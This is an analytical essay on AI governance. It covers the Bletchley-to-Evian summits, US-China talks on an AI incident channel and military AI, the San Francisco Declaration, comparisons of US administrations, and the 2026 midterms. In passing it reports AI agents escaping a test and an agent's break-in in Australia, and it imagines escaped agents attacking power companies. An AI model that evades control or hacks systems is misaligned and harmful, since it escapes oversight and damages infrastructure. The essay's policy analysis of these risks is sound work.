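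The United States, Britain and the EU signed one binding treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, in September 2024, but it concerns human rights and democracy and leaves out national security.

### From Bletchley to Evian

Rishi Sunak hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not. They promised to study the risks together and develop their own policies, which could differ. China signed the declaration but did not join the smaller group of governments that met developers on the second day to discuss testing models before release.

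The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a review of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The review gives governments a common account of the evidence, which would be useful if they ever negotiate limits, but it doesn't recommend policies.

Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit, in Seoul, in May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to link their AI safety institutes in a network. Sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, xAI and China's Zhipu, promised more than the governments did. Each said it would publish the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

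No earlier summit text had contained a promise to stop, but each company sets its own threshold and judges whether it has crossed it. Ministers at Seoul hoped to propose their own thresholds before the next summit, but that summit's declaration contains none. By then, most of the large American developers had published a policy, though xAI's was only a draft and several other signatories had published none.

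The third summit took place in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that contained little about dangerous models. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech there against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text didn't adequately address national security and lacked practical detail on global governance. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity".

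At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration that dealt mostly with spreading the benefits of AI. The United States signed this one, even though Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The declaration was voluntary, so signing it did not conflict with that position.

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, endorsed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023. Its leaders met the heads of AI companies at Evian in France in June 2026. Trump and Amodei met there while the export controls on two Anthropic models were in force. The US government and Anthropic later settled that dispute, but the settlement gave the other six leaders no say over the next model.

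### Biden, Xi and nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and both sides called the meeting "constructive" (Xu and Yang, *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation*, 2024). Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024) reported that a Chinese press release in August indicated that a second round would be held. That round had not taken place when Biden left office. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the talks modest.

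When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024, they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House. They also called for care in developing military AI. Pravda's *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*, a Slovak report, noted at the time that it was unclear whether any talks or measures would follow.

Biden and Xi Jinping's agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons required little of either side. A month earlier, Biden had already banned American agencies from using AI to remove humans from a president's launch decision. The agreement also leaves considerable room for AI in the steps before the decision. Suppose a model that reads satellite data reports 200 incoming missiles, a second model recommends targets, and an officer gives the president six minutes to choose. A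 human still makes the decision, but if the first model is wrong, human control may not prevent a disaster. Neither country can inspect the other's command systems to check whether it is complying.

The statement was still worth making because it set a standard that officials can cite when someone proposes automating a launch, and because it showed that the two governments could agree on a limit to AI while competing over it.

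### Trump and Xi's first two meetings of 2026

In Beijing during Trump's May 2026 visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking" and would agree on practices to keep models away from "nonstate actors", according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to government talks, but described the aim more loosely, as making AI serve human progress and the common welfare (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

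Bessent's aim is hard to reconcile with China's many open-weight models, which anyone can download, including terrorist groups. China would have to restrict these models to prevent that, but Xi publicly encouraged open-source AI two months later.

Shortly before Xi's return visit in September, Bessent negotiated for 12 hours in New York with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* reported that Bessent wanted an "incident line" between the governments, to be followed by shared procedures for specific threats, including autonomous agents that nobody can control. Loss of control was therefore on the agenda with China, although Trump had left it out of the test in his June order. China's Commerce Ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade talks (Global Times' *China,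 US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

The US and Chinese governments' accounts of the Washington summit of 23–25 September agree on the main points about AI, and neither describes a limit on what anyone may build. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, a further exchange by November, and an agreement to set up a channel for incidents. The Chinese release includes the same three items in its list of eight outcomes (Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026)).

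The White House reported that Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Beijing replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The choice of term hardly matters for safety, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution when only one government reports an agreement.

Xi and Trump also wanted different things from cooperation. Xi said the countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. Trump told reporters as the visit ended that America was leading by "at least a year" and that he was "not looking to open it up" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

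### What the incident channel is for

If AI agents escaped from a test at an American company and started breaking into Chinese power companies, Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American computers and have to decide whether it was an act of war. A quick message admitting that the agents were out of control and explaining how to block them could prevent retaliation and limit the damage.

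The channel was not working by mid-November. Officials had relied mostly on direct contact between senior people, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

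Even through a working channel, a government can share only what it knows, and no federal law clearly requires a developer to tell the US government promptly about an incident like the OpenAI agent's break-in in Australia. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues more broadly that the presidents' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless both countries have agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and act on the results.

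### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November, four days before Trump and Xi met again, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

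The signatories declared a "common understanding" that they should protect sensitive technologies, such as chips and chipmaking materials, and critical infrastructure, such as ports and power supplies. They also resolved to set up working groups, and one of the five proposed would cover the security and resilience of AI, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which prints the text.

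Better protection against theft would make it harder for a dangerous model to spread. But the declaration mainly protects the supply of AI, and its signatories did not agree to test models or slow their development. China's Foreign Ministry responded on 16 November that it opposed "closed, exclusive groupings". The same day, the Commerce Department tightened US limits on China by restricting Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips. Trump arrived in Shenzhen that week to discuss shared risks.

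### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi met on 19 November during a summit of APEC, the forum of Pacific economies. In the Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control at all times (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The Chinese side also reported a joint pledge to cooperate more on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

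Bessent was more specific on American television the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview, he said no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

Some warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles without a sailor approving each shot. The first of these rules would forbid that, but the second probably would not. Both go further than Biden and Xi's statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Xi's reported words about human control were general, though, and did not mention military decisions.

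The agreement is also in tension with the Pentagon's position in its dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons. Officials could say that they objected to a supplier setting the limit, and that a president may set one himself. If so, he could order the armed forces to observe the limit regardless of what China did.

Trump announced the "joint guardrails" on 20 November. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he joked that super intelligence "may be too super", but did not say what the guardrails would be or when the countries would negotiate them. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

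### What Trump told the UN and APEC

In his speech to the United Nations on 22 September, Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme of control" for AI. He also said "we have to be careful" and that the Justice Department would watch the technology closely. Within a few sentences, he promised that law enforcement would "rein things in" if necessary and that his government would encourage AI, "not rein it in" (RedState's *Trump* (2026)). UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for international cooperation and considers runaway AI an existential threat, according to Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026).

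Trump was milder in Shenzhen on 19 November. He told APEC leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", which they had to manage very carefully. He then said the United States opposed any form of "globalist" regulation, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026) and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. Hindustan Times reported the word as "robust".

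The president much more likely said "globalist" than "robust". "Globalist" matches his UN speech, and even the Hindustan Times summarised his point as keeping American innovation out of foreign control. Opposing "robust" regulation would have meant opposing strong rules at home as well. But whichever word he used, he went on to oppose "anything to control or stifle" AI, which is broad enough to cover domestic rules. Taken literally, it would also cover the guardrails he announced the next day.

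Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor, offered a way to reconcile the two positions. He thought Washington wanted to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). On that reading, Trump objects to a world body with power over American companies but not to a bargain between two presidents.

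No international body can make binding rules on AI. In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular discussion among governments, but neither has that power. A treaty would bind the United States only if it joined, and Andy Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact needs consensus in the G20, so the United States could block it. Trump can therefore refuse any international rule he dislikes, which makes it less risky for him to negotiate one.

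### Would shared limits hold America back?

Whether international rules would make America lose its lead, as Trump claims, depends on the kind of rule. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead, as he says, and both countries normally advance at the same pace. The table gives the gap in months of progress at that pace.

| Rule | American lead after one year |
|---|---|
| No limit | 12 months |
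| Both countries advance at half speed | 12 months |
| Both promise half speed, but China secretly keeps its normal pace | 6 months |
| Neither may go beyond today's best American model | None |

He is right about the fixed ceiling, because it stops the leader first and lets everyone else catch up. But a speed limit that both countries obey leaves the lead intact. It also gives America more warning, since China would need 24 months instead of 12 to reach today's American level. The drawback is that Americans would wait longer for the benefits of better models, though China would too.

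The main argument for shared limits is that governments may race even when they would like more time for safety work, because each expects its rival to keep going. If each can see that the other has slowed down, neither has that reason to race.

Wanting to win is another reason for each country to race. Trump's claim that whoever wins AI "wins" implies a prize large enough to make cheating on a deal tempting, and the more literally both presidents believe it, the less either can rely on the other's promises. But the danger of losing control of AI is a reason to make a deal, because both countries would suffer if misaligned agents took over much of the internet, whichever country had built them. So the case for a deal is strongest if leaders fear their own models as well as each other's.

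America's ability to detect cheating matters more than its trust in China. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles without trusting each other. They relied on satellites at first and later added inspectors. Verification of AI limits wouldn't have to be perfect. In the example, cheating that America discovered after three months would shorten its lead by six weeks. But if the lead is only four months, eight months of undetected cheating would eliminate it.

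Checking compliance with an AI agreement would be harder than counting missiles. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Smaller training runs are easier to hide, and Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors would probably need access to the data centres or to records from the chips, but Trump has said he doesn't want to open up American AI to China.

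The measures the two governments have discussed so far avoid this difficulty because they barely affect the race. A warning about an escaped agent doesn't slow anyone's research, and Bessent said that keeping humans in charge of major military operations had nothing to do with competition. Trump's objection to international rules is therefore no reason to delay the incident channel, which he has already agreed to set up.

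## How do the administrations compare?

The Obama and first Trump administrations mostly governed before companies sold general-purpose AI models, so they had little to restrict. Biden required developers to report on their largest models, and officials in Trump's second term forced two models off the market.

| | Obama | Trump, first term | Biden | Trump, second term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks acknowledged | Misuse, bias and job losses; loss of control as a distant possibility | Discrimination, malicious use and theft of technology; a brief warning about AI goals diverging from people's | Misuse, weapons, discrimination and models that evade human control | Cyberattacks and weapons from 2025; alignment and escaped agents from September 2026 |
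| What triggers scrutiny | Existing rules for the product concerned | Existing rules for the product concerned | More than 10²⁶ operations in training, or 10²³ for biology | A classified test of hacking ability |
| Who tests models | No federal tester | No federal tester | Developers, and the AI Safety Institute by agreement | Developers, CAISI, security agencies and, under the accord, outside auditors |
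| Binding force on developers | None | None | A duty to report, with no minimum safety standard | None under the June 2026 order or the accord; export controls bound one company for 18 days |
| What the public can see | The reports and their reasoning | The orders and guidance | The rules and some test results, but not companies' reports | The order and the accord, but not the framework, threshold or reviews |
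| Any model held back? | No | No | No | Yes: two by legal order and GPT-5.6 by request |

The last column combines two very different periods. In January 2026 it would have shown no trigger, no duty on developers and no model held back. Explaining how Trump differs from Biden therefore also requires explaining why Trump's own policy changed between January and June 2026.

### The 2023 commitments and the 2026 accord

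The companies' promises to Biden were mainly about their models, while their promises to Trump are mainly about the people and software that monitor those models.

In 2023, AI companies promised to guard unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who find flaws, mark AI-generated images and audio, tell governments about dangerous capabilities, and publish safety test results. The accord contains none of these promises. It adds a commitment to monitor alignment during training and to have staff, outsiders and directors check that monitoring.

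The 2023 promises would be relevant if a spy copied a model's weights, and the accord's if agents escaped from a test, as they did in July 2026. Trump never cancelled the 2023 commitments, so on paper every company that signed the accord, except xAI, has made both sets of promises.

Both texts also mention future legislation. The companies that made promises in 2023 meant to keep them until regulations covered the same issues. The accord's measures could eventually become part of "laws or regulations", a reference that Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls vague. The people involved already interpret the accord differently. Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

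### The compute threshold and the cyber test

Biden's threshold would have missed a model that was trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations in total and is excellent at breaking into networks, but Trump's test would catch it. The reverse is true of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations that is dangerous in biology but poor at hacking.

Biden's order required developers to send officials documents, including plans for future training. Under Trump's order, officials can get the model itself for up to 30 days and run their own tests, but developers can decline to provide it. Access to the model is much more useful than documents if the developer's own tests were poor.

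A government could use both, since even Heim and Koessler wanted compute only as a first filter. De Mooy likewise calls it "a screen, not a definition of risk". She wants governments to pair any trigger with tests for dangerous capabilities, checks for important changes after training, and a power to update the criteria.

Legislators still use Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than that, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the threshold. That may matter less in a law that covers developers rather than individual models, because a single model above the threshold is enough to include a company, but a developer that never trains one would be exempt.

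### Why did a president who rejected regulation restrict models?

The White House's fact sheet for the June 2026 order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), credits Trump with eliminating Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies". Ten days later, his Commerce Department imposed controls that cut off every customer's access to two models. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress calls Biden's rules for AI and cloud companies "small in comparison" with what Trump has assembled.

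Biden never faced the same decision, because no company released a model as good at hacking as Mythos while he was in office. Conner, who does not admire Trump, accepts that another administration might have acted similarly. So Biden's record of holding back no models is weak evidence of what he would have done with Fable 5.

Trump objected to standing rules, but he has been quite willing to use government power on one company at a time. Lau and colleagues report that in November he personally lobbied Nvidia's board to bring back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. Avoiding standing rules left the administration freer to act as it liked, because such rules constrain officials as well as companies. For example, a published threshold would have made Fable 5 harder to withdraw if the model fell below it.

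In June, officials had no agreed procedure for deciding when to act, and Biden had not created one either. It is partly true that Trump had discarded the milder tools in 2025 and had only harsh ones left, but a lack of reports from developers does not explain what happened, since CAISI had already tested Fable's safeguards. An unnamed senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the Atlantic Council. Even by that account, officials gave the company hours to settle a question for which a written procedure might have allowed days.

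The Atlantic Council suggests a possible procedure in which officials would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials had new evidence. The June controls lasted less than 30 days, so the time limit would not have changed the outcome. Requiring a written finding might have changed it, because officials would have had to say what was wrong.

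The contradiction remains for Vance and Sacks, who had argued against slowing companies down at all. In *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a commentator on the forum LessWrong described the June order as a win for the "safety contingent" in the administration and a significant loss for Sacks' wing. If that is right, part of the apparent paradox comes from treating a divided administration as if it had one view.

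### What explains the differences?

**Party ideology** is the most familiar explanation. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *How AI could drive 2026 midterm elections* (2025), Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier argued that Republicans doubted the case for any regulation of the AI industry, while Democrats stressed consumer protection and resisted corporate power. They saw this split as a reflection of the parties' historical positions. This explanation fits Trump's revocation of Biden's order and Biden's attention to discrimination, but not Trump's first term, when his policy was close to Obama's, or the events of June 2026, when the party in power had not changed.

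It fits the states poorly too. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wrote a bill that would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable" bill, and the bill died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Voters may have had other reasons for choosing him, but his interest in AI safety clearly did not keep him from winning.

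**More capable models** explain the timing much better. Trump's policy changed within two months of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, though many of his advisers were the same. *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, by the law firm McDermott, traces the shift from orders that mostly removed rules to one that gives security agencies a role. The Brennan Center (2026) similarly sees an administration caught between its dislike of regulation and security risks it could not ignore. But capability can't explain why the scheme is voluntary, secret and limited to hacking, since European governments faced the same models and had chosen a public law. Nor can it explain why Trump removed rules in January 2025, when models were improving quickly.

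**Industry lobbying** seems to have affected the details more than the direction. Defense One (2026) blames industry complaints for the failure of the May draft of the June order. But those complaints mainly won a shorter review, and some in the industry had wanted it cut to 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *New executive order marks a shift toward hands on AI oversight* (2026) finds that the core of the draft survived intact.

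Lobbyists had a clearer success with the December 2025 order against state AI laws. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, argue that it "pointedly supported industry lobbyists" at the expense of consumers and advocates. But AI companies don't all want the same policy, since OpenAI reportedly backed the draft that Meta and xAI opposed, and Anthropic has asked for a law.

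**Rivalry with China** is the reason Trump gives most often, but it can justify opposite policies. He cited it when he cancelled the May signing, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited Chinese military intelligence when he restricted Anthropic's models. The risk-intelligence firm RANE warned that the June restrictions could slow American innovation and hand Chinese developers a victory. The administration's chip policy is also hard to explain this way. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to records that Lau and colleagues describe, although none had shipped by then. A government that cared only about its lead over China would be unlikely to approve those sales unless it believed Nvidia's argument that they keep China dependent on American technology.

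**Public opinion** probably mattered least in June and more in September. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports an October survey in which 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI. Trump's order against state laws ran counter to that preference, so popular demand alone did not move him. The accord came five weeks before an election but also after a summer of escaped agents, and the timing alone can't show which mattered.

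My reading of this evidence would be too neat if it picked one winner, since several causes operated at once. Some future events would help to separate them:

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Party ideology | A Democratic president in 2029 replaces voluntary review with legal duties, although the models and China's position have changed little |
| More capable models | Officials extend testing to biology or open-weight models soon after one shows a new danger, whoever built it |
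| Industry lobbying | Drafts and emails show officials changing particular terms after particular companies objected |
| Rivalry with China | Officials relax restrictions when America's measured lead shrinks and tighten them when it grows |
| Public opinion | Policy follows the polls at times when no new model or incident could explain the change |

The evidence on lobbying could come first, because starting in January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena documents such as the withheld draft order of 24 May.

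### Why could each president undo the last one's work?

The administrations relied mostly on measures that a successor could cancel unilaterally, but only one wholesale reversal has occurred, in January 2025. Obama left reports that needed no repeal, and Biden kept both of Trump's first-term AI orders.

A permanent rule would have partly protected Biden's reporting duty, since an agency normally has to consult the public before repealing one. But officials can stop enforcing a rule without first repealing it, as Trump's did with the January 2025 export rule.

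Voluntary measures have lasted longer. The testing institute that Biden's administration created still exists, now under its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026).

A statute lasts longer still. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* reproduces, has remained in force through two changes of president. It coordinates federal AI research but puts no safety duties on developers. Congress included it in the annual defence bill, which Trump vetoed over unrelated matters, and overrode the veto on 1 January 2021.

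Trump's 2026 framework is easier to undo than anything Biden issued. Because the text is secret, Trump or a successor could rewrite it without the public knowing.

The powers used to impose controls on Anthropic may be harder to remove than the controls themselves. Lutnick withdrew the controls before a court ruled on them, so a president of either party could try to impose similar ones in 2029. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that a regulatory choke point built with good intentions becomes "a tool of political power" for whoever inherits it.

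### What do the 2026 midterms change?

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. By 1 December they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026) doubts that AI decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both can be true, because a voter may care a lot about AI and vote for the party they would have chosen anyway.

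The new majorities can investigate without Trump's agreement. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. From January, Democrats will be able to back such requests with subpoenas. They will also be able to demand the secret framework, although the White House may fight that demand in court.

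Legislation is harder because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, an override would take two-thirds of those voting in each house. If every member voted, that would be 290 representatives and 67 senators, which would require every Democrat plus about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Revell (2026) also stresses in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that the veto remains.

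Hashim, who is more hopeful than most, expects a bill requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models to pass early in 2027. He thinks Trump might sign it, because the defeat could turn him against the advisers who opposed regulation and because AI companies are softening their opposition. National Law Review considers gridlock a real possibility until the 2028 elections, since Democrats also disagree among themselves about licensing, liability and taxes.

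The election made a strong bill more likely to reach Trump, but it may also have made him less likely to sign one. Above all, he wants Congress to set a national standard that overrides state laws. Before November, Democrats had reason to give him that in exchange for safety duties. Now Lori Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would leave stricter state laws in place. It would also add audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help to build their successors, and Trump has resisted duties of this kind.

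Narrower measures are more likely to pass. Requiring companies to report incidents would put into law what Trump's own task force has already told them to do. Congress could attach the requirement to a defence or spending bill that he would be reluctant to veto. Leaders of both parties already support adding chip export limits to this year's defence bill. WilmerHale points out that a serious AI-assisted cyberattack could also change what either party will accept.

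The hardest provision to settle may be the power to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a frontier model's development, release or internal use if it posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". That would give the kind of power Lutnick improvised in June a firm legal basis and extend it to unreleased models. Trump's appointee would hold this power until January 2029, so Democrats who objected to the June controls would have to decide how far they trust court review to restrain him.
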